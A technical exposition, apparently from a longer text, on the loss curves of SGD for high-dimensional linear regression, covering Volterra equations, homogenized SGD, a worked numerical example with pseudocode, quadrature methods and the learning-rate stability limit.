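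$$-2\lambda_j c_j^2 + 2\sqrt{\lambda_j/\delta}\;\zeta_j c_j + \tau\lambda_j L(t) .$$

The first term makes the component decay at rate $2\lambda_j$. The last term adds error to it in proportion to $\lambda_j$ and the total loss, regardless of the size of $c_j$. Directions that training has already learned therefore gain new error from those it has not. If $L$ stayed constant, sampling noise would contribute the same amount, $\tau L/2$, to every squared component with a positive eigenvalue, because decay and noise are both proportional to $\lambda_j$. This contribution would take longer to build up in directions with small eigenvalues.

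### Summing over the directions

Without label noise the equation for $c_j^2$ is linear, and its solution is

$$c_j^2(t) = e^{-2\lambda_j t}\,c_j^2(0) + \tau\lambda_j\int_0^t e^{-2\lambda_j(t-s)}L(s)\,ds .$$

Multiplying by $\lambda_j$ and averaging over the $d$ directions gives

$$L(t) = \rho^2 H_1(t) + \tau\int_0^t H_2(t-s)\,L(s)\,ds ,$$

the equation that the cavity argument produced by way of two random processes and four unknown functions. The kernel $H_2$ contains the square of the eigenvalue. One factor comes from the share of noise that the direction receives, and the other from the weight with which the direction enters the training loss. The test loss gives all directions equal weight, so its kernel is $H_1$.

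With label noise, the middle term contains $c_j$ itself, so the squares alone no longer form a closed system. Because the $\zeta_j$ have random signs, the fluctuations of $c_j$ around its mean path cancel in the sum over $j$, and only the mean path contributes. The mean path is gradient flow, so label noise only changes the known terms, which become the $L_0$ and $R_0$ found earlier.

Paquette and colleagues show that, at finite size, the training loss solves the same Volterra equation with two small errors, one in the known term and one in the kernel. Because Volterra equations are stable under such perturbations, the gap between the loss and its limit vanishes uniformly over a time interval if both errors do. The hard part of the proof is bounding the errors, especially the random part of each component, which the drift leaves out.

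### Where the singular vectors matter

The key step is replacing the weighted average by $L$. It requires delocalized singular vectors, meaning that every direction involves all the samples to a similar degree, with entries $a_{ij}$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. A single $a_{ij}^2$ can still be several times larger or smaller than $1/n$, and these fluctuations average out only in sums over many samples. In 2021 Paquette and colleagues assumed orthogonal invariance, meaning that rotating the rows or the columns of $X$ does not change its distribution, so the singular vectors point in uniformly random directions. They rely on this assumption most for the replacement. They also use a weaker consequence, that no entry of any $a_j$ is too large, to limit how far a single update can move one component.

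A small example shows what goes wrong without delocalization. Suppose that every data vector has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, and that half the features occur in three samples each and the other half in one. Then $\delta = 2$, and $S$ has the eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 in equal numbers. Each direction involves at most three samples, whose residuals without label noise all equal $c_j$. The weighted average of squared residuals is then $c_j^2$ and not $L$, so every direction gets back exactly the noise it generates. At $\tau = 0.8$ and $\rho^2=1$ the average training loss is

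$$0.75\,e^{-1.8t} + 0.25\,e^{-0.6t} .$$

Paquette and colleagues point out that a matrix with delocalized singular vectors can have any eigenvalues one likes, including these. For such a matrix the Volterra equation gives

$$0.5\,e^{-2.17t} + 0.5\,e^{-0.83t} .$$

Two data sets with identical eigenvalues can have different loss curves. At $t=5$ the loss is 0.0125 when every data vector has a single nonzero entry and 0.0079 when the data are delocalized. In the first case, nearly all the loss late in training lies in the slow directions, and all the noise it generates stays there. In the second, three quarters of the noise goes to the fast directions, where it decays sooner, and the slow directions hold only about 60 percent of the late loss.

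Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) make a related point in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, using data vectors with a single nonzero entry. SGD on such data amounts to full-batch gradient descent, so whether one is more efficient than the other depends on the data.

Orthogonal invariance holds for independent Gaussian features and for products of Gaussian matrices, but few real data sets satisfy it. The 2021 simulations already suggested that the assumption is stronger than necessary. Features from a one-hidden-layer network with random weights violate it, yet with $n = 1000$ the predicted curve still overlapped the SGD runs at every step size tried.

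### Homogenized SGD

One can build the replacement of squared residuals by their average into the noise of a diffusion from the start. Stochastic gradient flow has noise with covariance $\frac{\tau}{\delta}\sum_i r_i^2\,x_ix_i^\top$ per unit of rescaled time, in which each sample contributes according to its own residual. Putting $L$ in place of every $r_i^2$ leaves $\frac{\tau}{\delta}L\,X^\top X = \tau L S$. The result is homogenized SGD,

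$$d\Theta = -\frac1\delta X^\top(X\Theta-y)\,dt + \sqrt{\tau\,L(\Theta)\,S}\;dW ,$$

where $W$ is a Brownian motion in $d$ dimensions and $\Theta$ starts at the same point as SGD. Mori and colleagues and, at the same time, Courtney and Elliot Paquette introduced it in 2021.

In rotated coordinates each component obeys

$$dc_j = \Big(-\lambda_j c_j + \sqrt{\lambda_j/\delta}\;\zeta_j\Big)dt + \sqrt{\tau\lambda_jL}\;dW_j .$$

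The drift of $c_j^2$ is now exactly the expression that SGD satisfies only approximately. The components interact through one number, $L$. Once $L$ follows a deterministic curve, they are independent Gaussian processes with known means and variances. This makes homogenized SGD much easier to solve than stochastic gradient flow, whose noise contains every residual separately. It also extends the calculation beyond the two losses. Paquette and colleagues treat any quadratic statistic,

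$$Q(\theta) = \frac1d\big(\theta^\top M\theta + h^\top\theta\big) + \text{const},$$

with a symmetric matrix $M$ and a vector $h$, and any bounded continuous learning-rate schedule. In the present notation, with time-dependent noise strength $\tau(s)$ and ridge strength $\nu$, the limiting curve is

$$Q(t) = Q_0(t) + \int_0^t \tau(s)\,H_M(t-s)\,L(s)\,ds,\qquad H_M(u) = \frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big(M S\,e^{-2(S+\nu)u}\big).$$

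Here $Q_0$ is the value of the statistic under gradient flow. When $M=S$, the statistic can be $L$ itself, and the formula becomes the Volterra equation. Once this equation is solved for $L$, computing any other statistic takes one more integration.

| Statistic | Matrix $M$ | Effect of sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| training loss $L$ | $S$ | kernel $H_2$ |
| test loss $R$, norm $q$ | identity | kernel $H_1$ |
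| overlap $m$ | 0 | none |
| test loss on fresh data whose features have covariance $C/d$ | $C$ | kernel $\frac1d\mathrm{tr}(CSe^{-2(S+\nu)u})$ |
| mean squared error over a chosen group of weights | projection onto that group | kernel with that projection |

The third row has no kernel because the overlap is linear in the weights, and noise with mean zero only affects squares. The fourth row covers tests on a population that differs from the training data, provided the true weights are the same. For correlated features, setting $C$ to the feature covariance gives the ordinary test loss. In that case the eigenvalues of $S$ are not enough, because the kernel also depends on how the eigenvectors of $S$ align with $C$.

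When $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, the kernel is nonnegative, and sampling noise can only raise the statistic. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues prove this more generally for any convex measure of test error, including errors on a shifted population. For the squared loss, averaging a diffusion over its mean-zero noise gives gradient flow. By Jensen's inequality, the expected error is therefore at least that of gradient flow at the same rescaled time. The same argument applies to SGD, whose average over batches is gradient descent. They conclude that the noise of SGD does not regularize least squares, and leave open whether it helps in non-convex problems.

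### What the theorems guarantee

The proof that SGD follows these curves has two parts. Paquette and colleagues first show that $L$ and $Q$ under homogenized SGD stay close to their deterministic curves. For every fixed time horizon and every power $D$ there is a constant $C$ with

$$\Pr\Big[\text{largest gap up to the horizon} > d^{-\epsilon/2}\Big] \le C\,d^{-D} .$$

This part requires bounded labels and data and a largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ no greater than $n\,d^{-\epsilon}$, so that no single direction dominates. It does not require delocalization. For independent features with $n$ proportional to $d$, any $\epsilon$ below 1 works. The permitted gap is then close to $1/\sqrt d$, the size of the fluctuations estimated from a single update at the beginning.

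Next they compare SGD with homogenized SGD and find a bound of the same form, conditional on the data matrix, the labels and the starting point. The comparison again requires delocalization, now stated as a set of conditions on the resolvent $(z - XX^\top)^{-1}$ for complex numbers $z$ away from the eigenvalues. They use the resolvent because its contour integrals give any smooth function of $S$, including the exponentials in the kernels. The conditions are weaker than orthogonal invariance, and data vectors made by multiplying vectors of independent entries by a covariance matrix satisfy them with high probability.

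The proof requires only that each of $n$ and $d$ is at most a fixed power of the other, so it also covers non-proportional cases such as $n = d^{3/2}$. The formulas contain the actual matrix $S$ rather than a limiting distribution, so one can insert the eigenvalues of a given data set directly.

These bounds describe how fast the error shrinks as the problem grows, but they do not provide an error bar for a particular run. The theorems do not give a value for the constant $C$, and if it is large, the bound on the probability can exceed 1 at moderate $d$. In the version for random data with a general covariance, the exponent is also an unspecified positive number.

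The comparison is between statistics, not weights. SGD and homogenized SGD use independent randomness, so their weight vectors differ, and Paquette and colleagues expect that no coupling of the two would make the distance between the vectors negligible.

### Four processes on least squares

Gradient flow, stochastic gradient flow and homogenized SGD all have the same average motion as SGD in the small-batch limit but differ in their noise.

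| | SGD | Stochastic gradient flow | Homogenized SGD | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise | jumps, each along one data vector | Gaussian, covariance $\frac{\tau}{\delta}\sum_i r_i^2x_ix_i^\top$ | Gaussian, covariance $\tau LS$ | none |
| overlap $m$ in the limit | $\rho^2(1-K_0)$ | same | same | same |
| $L$, $R$ and $q$ in the limit | Volterra equations | same | same | lower |
| noise that a sample's own visits add to its residual | in proportion to that residual | in proportion to that residual | no separate contribution | none |

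The entries for the overlap assume independent features and no ridge penalty. The last row shows why homogenized SGD can predict the losses correctly but not the behavior of individual samples. Homogenized SGD adds noise of the same variance to every residual, $\tau L\,x_i^\top S x_i \approx \tau L(1+1/\delta)$ per unit of time, which matches the average rate at which noise raises the squared residuals in SGD. But it gives a sample with zero residual as much noise as a sample with a large one. If the label noise is Gaussian, the residuals remain Gaussian throughout training under homogenized SGD but not under SGD, which visits some samples more often than others. Homogenized SGD therefore correctly predicts the mean squared residual but not, say, the share of training labels that the model fits to within 0.1.

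Stochastic gradient flow is closer to SGD, which is why Fan and Wang studied it. But for a long time nobody had shown that it was accurate in high dimensions. Paquette and colleagues observe in the homogenization paper that the existing error bounds covered only a vanishing fraction of an epoch, and that even over that short time the error did not shrink as the problem grew.

### Does stochastic gradient flow fluctuate too much?

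In 2021, Paquette and colleagues wrote that stochastic gradient flow has the correct mean but does not capture the concentration of SGD and greatly overestimates the fluctuations of the loss. In their comparison, with $d/n = 1.2$, $n = 1000$ and ten runs of each method, it fitted SGD well only at small step sizes. Yet by the 2026 theorems of Fan and Wang and of Nishiyama and Imaizumi, its quadratic statistics converge to the same deterministic curves as those of SGD at any fixed learning rate. Stochastic gradient flow does concentrate if its fluctuations vanish as the problem grows.

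Both observations fit together once one compares the size of the fluctuations at finite $d$. Without label noise, an update on sample $i$ changes the excess test loss by

$$\Delta e = -\frac{2\tau}{d}r_i^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{d}r_i^2 = -\frac{\tau(2-\tau)}{d}\,r_i^2 .$$

Under SGD, the first- and second-order terms come from the same draw and partly cancel. In a diffusion, the second-order term becomes a steady drift, and only the first-order term remains random. If the residuals have the same distribution, the loss therefore fluctuates more under stochastic gradient flow than under SGD, by a factor of $1/(1-\tau/2)$, which is 1.05 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 5 at $\tau = 1.6$. The fluctuations under homogenized SGD differ from both, because its noise does not depend on the spread of the squared residuals.

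The table gives the standard deviation that the sampling noise would produce in the test loss during one unit of rescaled time, with $d = 1000$, $\rho^2 = 1$ and no label noise, if the residuals kept their initial Gaussian distribution. (In a real run the loss falls, so the numbers are rough.)

| $\tau$ | SGD | Stochastic gradient flow | Homogenized SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
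| 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.080 | 0.057 |
| 1.6 | 0.023 | 0.113 | 0.080 |

All of these entries shrink like $1/\sqrt d$, so they are ten times smaller at $d = 100{,}000$ than at $d = 1{,}000$. The 2021 remark is right about moderate problem sizes and large learning rates, but the 2026 theorems show that it is false in the limit.

At large learning rates the gap also tends to widen during training. When $\tau<2$, visiting a sample in SGD never enlarges its residual. The corresponding noise in stochastic gradient flow can enlarge it, and once $\tau$ exceeds $2/3$ this noise raises the mean fourth power of the residuals, even though the mean square behaves exactly as in SGD. A few samples then acquire very large residuals, and the fluctuations of the loss depend on these. To draw a band around a predicted curve, it is therefore better to repeat SGD a few times than to simulate either diffusion.

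### What each derivation can do that the other cannot

The comparison theorems for homogenized SGD apply to quadratic statistics, but many questions about a trained model, such as how many weights exceed a threshold or how the residuals spread across the training set, depend on a whole distribution. DMFT gives this distribution jointly at several times, and for the residuals it distinguishes SGD from its diffusion approximations. It also handles non-quadratic penalties, for which the directions $b_j$ no longer evolve separately even when the loss is known.

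The larger difference concerns nonlinear losses. In the rotated coordinates, the squared loss makes every update linear in the weights, so each direction couples to the others only through $L$. With another loss, the average update mixes the directions. The approach still works if each sample is new, because the residuals then depend on the past only through the current weights. *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (2023) uses a homogenized SGD for one-pass training of generalized linear models and multi-index models, whose labels depend on a few projections of the features. Its noise term uses the population covariance of the features instead of $S$ and an average over fresh samples instead of the training loss. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that SGD and homogenized SGD agree in high dimensions for models that are linear in the features but train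 the square roots of their weights, even at step sizes at or above the convergence threshold. When training reuses a fixed data set and the loss is nonlinear, a sample's residual depends on how often training has visited it, so the Poisson clocks of the mean-field equations are needed to track the visits.

For the squared loss, however, the eigenvalue method covers cases that the small-batch DMFT theorems do not. Those theorems assume independent features of equal variance and $n$ proportional to $d$. Paquette and colleagues allow a general covariance and other relations between $n$ and $d$, and their bounds also hold at finite size. With correlated features, one can compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $S$ from the data and put them into the formula for $H_M$.

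## Solving the equations for a given problem, with a worked example

Predicting a loss curve requires the four numbers $\delta$, $\rho^2$, $\sigma^2$ and $\tau$, and the spectral distribution $\mu$. A program of about thirty lines computes the curve from these inputs in well under a second. Its running time does not depend on $n$ or $d$, because the data enter only through these inputs.

### The procedure

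1. Compute $\delta = n/d$, the noise strength $\tau$ and the conversion from updates to rescaled time.
2. Estimate $\rho^2$ and $\sigma^2$. The mean square of the labels is $\rho^2+\sigma^2$. If $\delta>1$, fit ordinary least squares and divide its mean squared training error by $1-1/\delta$, which gives $\sigma^2$. If $\delta<1$, that training error is zero. The smallest weight vector that fits the data then has test loss $\rho^2(1-\delta)+\sigma^2/(1-\delta)$. Measuring this on held-out data gives a second equation for the two unknowns.
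3. Choose the spectrum. For independent features of equal variance, take the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Otherwise, use the eigenvalues of $S$ itself.
4. Choose a time step $h$ and tabulate $L_0$, $R_0$, $H_1$ and $H_2$ at the times $t_j = jh$.
5. March the equation for $L$ forward in time.
6. Compute $R$ with one more integral over the known values of $L$.
7. If needed, compute $m = \rho^2(1-K_0(t))$ and $q = R+2m-\rho^2-\sigma^2$.

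For step 5, the trapezoidal rule replaces the integral by a sum in which the two end values count half. Write $L_j$ for $L(t_j)$ and $L_{0,j}$ for $L_0(t_j)$. The unknown $L_j$ appears on both sides, but the equation is linear, so one can solve for it directly:

$$L_j = \frac{L_{0,j}+\tau h\Big[\tfrac12H_2(t_j)\,L(0)+\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}H_2(t_j-t_i)\,L_i\Big]}{1-\tfrac12\tau h\,H_2(0)} .$$

Since $H_2(0) = 1+1/\delta$, the denominator is positive for any reasonable $h$.

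Step 4 requires integrals over $\mu$. The substitution $x = 1+\frac1\delta+\frac{2}{\sqrt\delta}\cos\varphi$ turns the Marchenko–Pastur density into $\frac2\pi\sin^2\!\varphi/x$ on $0<\varphi<\pi$. This function is smooth, so a sum over equally spaced angles is very accurate. The program below uses $N$ intervals in $\varphi$ and $J$ time steps.

```
for k = 1 .. N-1:
    phi  = k*pi/N
    x[k] = 1 + 1/delta + 2*cos(phi)/sqrt(delta)
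    w[k] = (2/N) * sin(phi)^2 / x[k]
x[0] = 0;  w[0] = 1 - sum(w[1..N-1])      # mass at zero

for j = 0 .. J:
    t = j*h
    H0[j] = sum(w * exp(-2*x*t))
    H1[j] = sum(w * x   * exp(-2*x*t))
    H2[j] = sum(w * x^2 * exp(-2*x*t))
    Phi   = sum(w * (1-exp(-x*t))^2 / x) / delta    # skip x = 0
    L0[j] = rho2*H1[j] + sigma2*(1 - (1-H0[j])/delta)
    R0[j] = rho2*H0[j] + sigma2*(1 + Phi)

L[0] = L0[0];  R[0] = R0[0]
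for j = 1 .. J:
    A = H2[j]*L[0]/2 + sum(H2[j-i]*L[i] for i = 1 .. j-1)
    L[j] = (L0[j] + tau*h*A) / (1 - tau*h*H2[0]/2)
    C = H1[j]*L[0]/2 + sum(H1[j-i]*L[i] for i = 1 .. j-1)
    R[j] = R0[j] + tau*h*(C + H1[0]*L[j]/2)
```

The line for `w[0]` sets it to the weight left over from the other nodes, which is $1-\delta$ if $\delta<1$ and almost zero if $\delta$ is well above 1. With $N=200$ the sums are accurate enough for most values of $\delta$. Close to $\delta=1$ the density is large near zero, so one should increase $N$ until the results stop changing.

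Tabulating takes about $JN$ evaluations of the exponential function. Each of the two integrals then takes about $J^2/2$ multiplications, or 320,000 for $J=800$. A general loss takes much more computation, because its mean-field equations do not reduce to equations for functions of a single time. For logistic regression, Nishiyama and Imaizumi sampled 8,000 random paths of each process, estimated the correlation and response functions from them, and repeated this until the functions stopped changing, after about ten rounds.

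### A run with four samples per feature

The example uses $\delta=4$, $\rho^2=1$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $\tau=1$. These values correspond, for instance, to a run with $n=8{,}000$ samples, $d=2{,}000$ standardised features, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01 on the loss with the factor $1/2$. Each update advances $t$ by 0.01, so an epoch of 400 updates advances it by 4.

The losses under gradient flow are

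$$L_0(t) = H_1(t)+0.1875+0.0625\,H_0(t),\qquad R_0(t) = H_0(t)+0.25+0.25\,\Phi(t).$$

Both losses start at $\rho^2+\sigma^2=1.25$. With a step of $h=0.1$, the first step of the march needs $L_0(0.1) = 1.0216$ and $H_2(0.1)=0.9393$:

$$L(0.1)\approx\frac{1.0216+0.1\times\tfrac12\times0.9393\times1.25}{1-\tfrac12\times0.1\times1.25} = 1.1524 .$$

The exact value is 1.1517. The error of the trapezoidal rule shrinks with the square of the step size $h$, but the feedback through $L$ amplifies it. The computed training loss levels off at 0.3773 with $h=0.1$ and at 0.3751 with $h=0.02$, while the exact limit is 0.375. A run with $\tau$ close to 2 has stronger feedback and needs a smaller step size.

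| $t$ | epochs | $L$, SGD | $R$, SGD | $L_0$, gradient flow | $R_0$, gradient flow | overlap $m$ | norm $q$, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.967 | 0.537 | 0.671 | 0.375 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.802 | 0.331 | 0.475 | 0.588 | 0.728 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.637 | 0.225 | 0.360 | 0.797 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.402 | 0.540 | 0.193 | 0.328 | 0.934 | 1.158 |
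| 8 | 2 | 0.377 | 0.520 | 0.188 | 0.330 | 0.988 | 1.246 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.521 | 0.188 | 0.333 | 0.999 | 1.269 |
| end | | 0.375 | 0.521 | 0.188 | 0.333 | 1 | 1.271 |

The final values can be computed from the equations without stepping through time. Once $L$ is constant, the integral in its equation is $L$ times $\int_0^\infty H_2(u)\,du$, which is half the mean of $\mu$, or 0.5. So $L = 0.1875+0.5L$, which gives $L = 0.375$. The integral of $H_1$ is also 0.5, so $R = 0.3333+0.5\times0.375 = 0.5208$. Sampling noise adds 0.1875 to each final loss.

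After one epoch the overlap is 0.934 and the training loss is within 0.03 of its final value, so further epochs at this learning rate gain little. The test loss under gradient flow is lower at $t=4$ than at the end, because at $t=4$ training has learned most of the signal but has not finished fitting the label noise. The same effect makes the test loss of SGD dip below its final value around the second epoch, but the dip of 0.001 is too small to see in a single run of this size.

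### Checking a program

Two formulas help to find errors. Differentiating the integral in the equation for $R$ and using the equation for $L$ gives

$$R(t)-R_0(t) = \int_0^t\big[2L_0(s)-(2-\tau)L(s)\big]\,ds ,$$

which holds for every $\delta$ and involves neither $H_1$ nor $H_2$. If the two sides differ by more than the step size explains, one of the tables is wrong.

The other check is an exact solution. For labels without noise, Paquette and colleagues solved the equation for $L$ with Laplace transforms in their 2021 paper. In the present notation,

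$$L(t) = \rho^2\,\frac{2-\tau}{\tau\delta}\int\frac{x\,e^{-2xt}\,d\mu(x)}{x^2-(1+\frac1\delta)(1-\frac\tau2)\,x+\frac{(2-\tau)^2}{2\tau\delta}} ,$$

as long as $\tau$ stays below a critical value, which is $4/3$ at $\delta=4$. Above it the solution has one more exponential term. With $\delta=4$, $\tau=1$, $\rho^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0$ the formula gives $L(1)=0.341$. The same method with label noise gives, for the run in the table,

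$$L(t) = \frac38+\int\frac{12x+1}{8\,(8x^2-5x+1)}\,e^{-2xt}\,d\mu(x).$$

### Repeated convolution

One can also solve the equation by substituting it into itself. Paquette and colleagues describe this method in their 2022 paper. Write $(H_2 * f)(t)$ for $\int_0^tH_2(t-s)f(s)\,ds$. Then

$$L = L_0+\tau\,H_2*L_0+\tau^2\,H_2*H_2*L_0+\cdots$$

$L_0$ is the loss under gradient flow, the next term is the noise that this loss generates, the third is the noise generated by that noise, and so on. Late in the example run, each term is half the one before, and the series sums to $0.1875\,(1+\frac12+\frac14+\cdots)=0.375$. Nine convolutions reduce the error to 0.0004. In general, the ratio of successive terms is $\tau/2$, so at $\tau=1.8$ the series needs dozens of terms.

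A single convolution takes as much computation as the whole march, so the march is faster for one learning rate. The series is useful for comparing many learning rates, because $\tau$ enters only through its powers. After computing the convolutions once, one can get the curve for any $\tau$ by summing them with different weights.

### Replacing the spectrum by a few nodes

The march is slow for long runs because every step sums over the entire past. A finite set of eigenvalues removes this sum. Replace $\mu$ by $M$ nodes $x_i$ with weights $w_i$ and define

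$$y_i(t) = \int_0^te^{-2x_i(t-s)}L(s)\,ds .$$

Differentiating gives $M$ linear differential equations,

$$y_i' = -2x_iy_i+L,\qquad L = L_0+\tau\sum_iw_ix_i^2\,y_i,\qquad R = R_0+\tau\sum_iw_ix_i\,y_i ,$$

with $y_i(0)=0$. The variable $y_i$ summarises all the past that matters for node $i$, and a time step costs only about $M$ operations. If the learning rate changes during training, use $y_i' = -2x_iy_i+\tau(t)L$ and drop $\tau$ from the two sums. For ridge regression, replace $2x_i$ by $2(x_i+\nu)$ in the differential equations and use the ridge versions of $L_0$ and $R_0$.

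The nodes in the program above work here too, and for $\delta=4$, $N=16$ is enough for three decimals. Gauss quadrature needs the fewest nodes. Its $M$ nodes and weights make the sum exact for every polynomial of degree up to $2M-1$. *Adaptive-precision computation of custom Gauss quadrature for statistical applications* (Kabaila, 2026) explains that the nodes are the eigenvalues of the Jacobi matrix, an $M\times M$ symmetric matrix with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. The weights are the squared first components of its unit eigenvectors. *Stability of the Lanczos algorithm on matrices with regular spectral distributions* (2023) gives the entries for the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. In the present notation, the diagonal is $1,\,1+\frac1\delta,\,1+\frac1\delta,\dots$, and every entry next to it is $1/\sqrt\delta$.

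For $\delta=4$ and two nodes, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad x_{1,2} = \frac{9\pm\sqrt{17}}8 = 1.640,\ 0.610,\qquad w_{1,2} = 0.379,\ 0.621 .$$

Solving the two differential equations by hand gives

$$L(t)\approx0.375+0.662\,e^{-0.825t}+0.213\,e^{-2.425t}.$$

At the times in the table, this differs from the exact training loss by at most about 0.003. The final training loss is exact because it depends on $\mu$ only through the mean eigenvalue, which the two nodes reproduce.

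The final test loss also contains the label noise that the model has fitted, and this is proportional to the mean of $1/x$. Since $1/x$ is not a polynomial, the rule gets it wrong. It gives $0.379/1.640+0.621/0.610 = 1.25$ instead of $4/3$, so the final test loss comes out as 0.516 for SGD, not 0.521, and as 0.328 for gradient flow, not 0.333. For $M$ nodes the mean of $1/x$ is the first entry of the inverse Jacobi matrix,

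$$\sum_i\frac{w_i}{x_i} = \frac{1-\delta^{-M}}{1-\delta^{-1}} ,$$

which is too small by the fraction $\delta^{-M}$. Five nodes reduce the error to 0.1 percent at $\delta=4$, but at $\delta=1.1$ it takes 49 nodes to get within 1 percent. More nodes are therefore necessary when $\delta$ is close to 1, the labels are noisy and training is long. For short runs fewer nodes suffice.

For other spectra, the entries of the Jacobi matrix have to be computed numerically. Kabaila warns that calculating them from the moments of the distribution is severely ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny rounding errors grow into large errors in the result. His software repeats the calculation at higher precision until successive results agree.

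For an actual data matrix, the Lanczos algorithm can compute the Jacobi matrix using only products of $S$ with vectors, without finding all $d$ eigenvalues. After $k$ steps it gives the top left $k\times k$ block, and *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) explains how this block yields the $k$-node Gauss rule. *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019) ran 30 steps from a single random vector on random covariance matrices with up to 10,000 features and twice as many samples, and plotted the resulting nodes and weights beside the full eigenvalue histograms. The algorithm is known to suffer from rounding errors. *Stability of the Lanczos algorithm* proves that these stay small for large random covariance matrices, provided the number of steps grows more slowly than about the 27th root of the matrix size. This guarantee hardly covers 30 steps, so it is worth checking whether the predicted curve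 changes with a different starting vector or a few more steps.

### Common slips

- Plotting the curve against epochs without converting time. In the example, one epoch is 4 units of $t$. Reading the curve at $t=1$ as the end of the first epoch gives a training loss of 0.681 instead of 0.402.
- Copying the constant-step formula from the 2022 paper of Paquette and colleagues. The exponent in its kernel lacks the learning rate, which their general formula includes. The two agree when $\tau=1$, so a test on the example above would not reveal the error. Test the program at another value of $\tau$ as well.
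- Halving only some of the terms. The equations stay correct if one multiplies every loss by $1/2$, including the constant $\sigma^2$. With half the training loss inside the integral for an unhalved $R$, the final test loss in the example would be 0.427 instead of 0.521.
- Forgetting to double the learning rate of a library that omits the factor $1/2$. The program then predicts a smooth curve for $\tau=1$, while the actual run has $\tau=2$ and does not converge.
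- Putting $R$ instead of $L$ under the integral in the equation for $R$. The mistake is harmless when $\delta$ is very large, but at $\delta=4$ it raises the final test loss to 0.667.
- Leaving out the mass at zero when $\delta<1$. At $\delta=0.5$ with $\rho^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the test loss would start at 0.75 instead of 1.25, and $L_0$ would end at $-0.25$. A negative training loss almost always has this cause.
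- Relying on a small Gauss rule to represent the mass at zero. At $\delta=0.25$, the two-node rule has no node at zero. It puts 85 percent of the weight at $x=0.17$, so the predicted test loss keeps falling where the true one levels off. It is better to handle the zero eigenvalues separately, as the program does.

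## Choosing the step size and predicting the final loss

A larger learning rate covers more rescaled time in each epoch, but it also adds more sampling noise. The noise slows convergence, raises the final loss, and beyond a certain point makes training diverge. For linear regression, all three effects follow from the memory kernel of the Volterra equation.

### The stability limit

The kernel $\tau H_2(u)$ is the rate at which a unit of training loss generates new loss after a delay $u$. Its total mass is

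$$\int_0^\infty \tau H_2(u)\,du = \tau\int\frac{x^2}{2x}\,d\mu(x) = \frac\tau2\int x\,d\mu(x) = \frac\tau2 .$$

The series of repeated convolutions, whose terms shrink by this factor, has a finite sum only if $\tau/2<1$, so training converges for

$$\tau < 2 .$$

The ratio $\delta$ does not appear because the mean eigenvalue is 1 at every $\delta$. At $\tau=2$, a visit flips the sign of a residual without shrinking it. For noiseless labels, the constant $L(t)=\rho^2$ then solves the equation, even though the weights keep moving. With noisy labels and $\delta>1$, the loss grows linearly at $\tau=2$, and above 2 it grows exponentially.

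For standardised features and a loss with the factor $1/2$, the limit on the learning rate in software is $2B/d$, which is 0.02 for 2,000 features and batches of 20. This rule assumes that $B$ is much smaller than $n$. Full-batch gradient descent is stable only if $\tau\delta\lambda_+<2$, which for independent features means $\tau<2/(\sqrt\delta+1)^2$, or 0.22 at $\delta=4$. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size therefore fails once the batch is a sizeable fraction of the data.

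A ridge penalty of strength $\nu$ makes the kernel decay faster, and the same integral gives the condition that Paquette and colleagues state in the 2022 homogenization paper:

$$\tau < \frac{2}{M},\qquad M = \int\frac{x^2}{x+\nu}\,d\mu(x) = 1-\nu+\nu^2G(\nu).$$

Here $G$ is the solution of the Marchenko–Pastur equation from the reduction to Volterra form. The penalties one would normally choose raise the limit only slightly. At $\delta=4$, $\rho^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the penalty that minimises the final test loss of gradient flow is $\nu=\sigma^2/(\delta\rho^2)=0.0625$, which raises the limit from 2 to 2.12. A penalty of $\nu=1$ raises it to 3.77. Between 2 and the new limit, a visit still enlarges the sample's own error, but the weights shrink enough between visits to make up for it.

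### The final losses

Late in a stable run $L$ is constant, and the noise integral equals $L$ times the mass of the kernel. Hence

$$L(\infty) = \frac{L_0(\infty)}{1-\tau/2},\qquad R(\infty) = R_0(\infty)+\frac\tau2\,L(\infty)\quad\text{for }\delta>1 .$$

The gradient-flow value is $L_0(\infty)=\sigma^2(1-1/\delta)$, so sampling noise adds

$$\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac1\delta\Big)\frac{\tau}{2-\tau}$$

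to each of the two losses. Even without sampling noise, fitting the label noise costs $\sigma^2/(\delta-1)$ in test loss. The two costs are equal when $\tau/(2-\tau)=\delta/(\delta-1)^2$, which gives $\tau=0.62$ at $\delta=4$ and $\tau=0.02$ at $\delta=100$. With many samples per feature there is little label noise left to overfit, and the step size accounts for most of the avoidable error.

When $\delta<1$, the model can fit every training label, so $L_0(\infty)=0$. The sampling noise vanishes along with the residuals, so a run at $\tau=1.5$ ends with the same test loss as gradient flow. At $\delta=1$, the training loss also tends to zero, but only like $1/\sqrt t$ if the labels are noisy.

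With a ridge penalty the training loss never reaches zero, so the cost returns for $\delta<1$:

$$L(\infty) = \frac{L_0(\infty)}{1-\tau M/2},\qquad R(\infty)-R_0(\infty) = \frac\tau2\,L(\infty)\int\frac{x}{x+\nu}\,d\mu(x).$$

Sampling noise usually adds little to the final test loss. For example, with $\delta=0.5$, $\rho^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, a penalty of $\nu=0.1$ lowers the final test loss of gradient flow from 1.000 to 0.937, and sampling noise at $\tau=1$ then adds 0.003.

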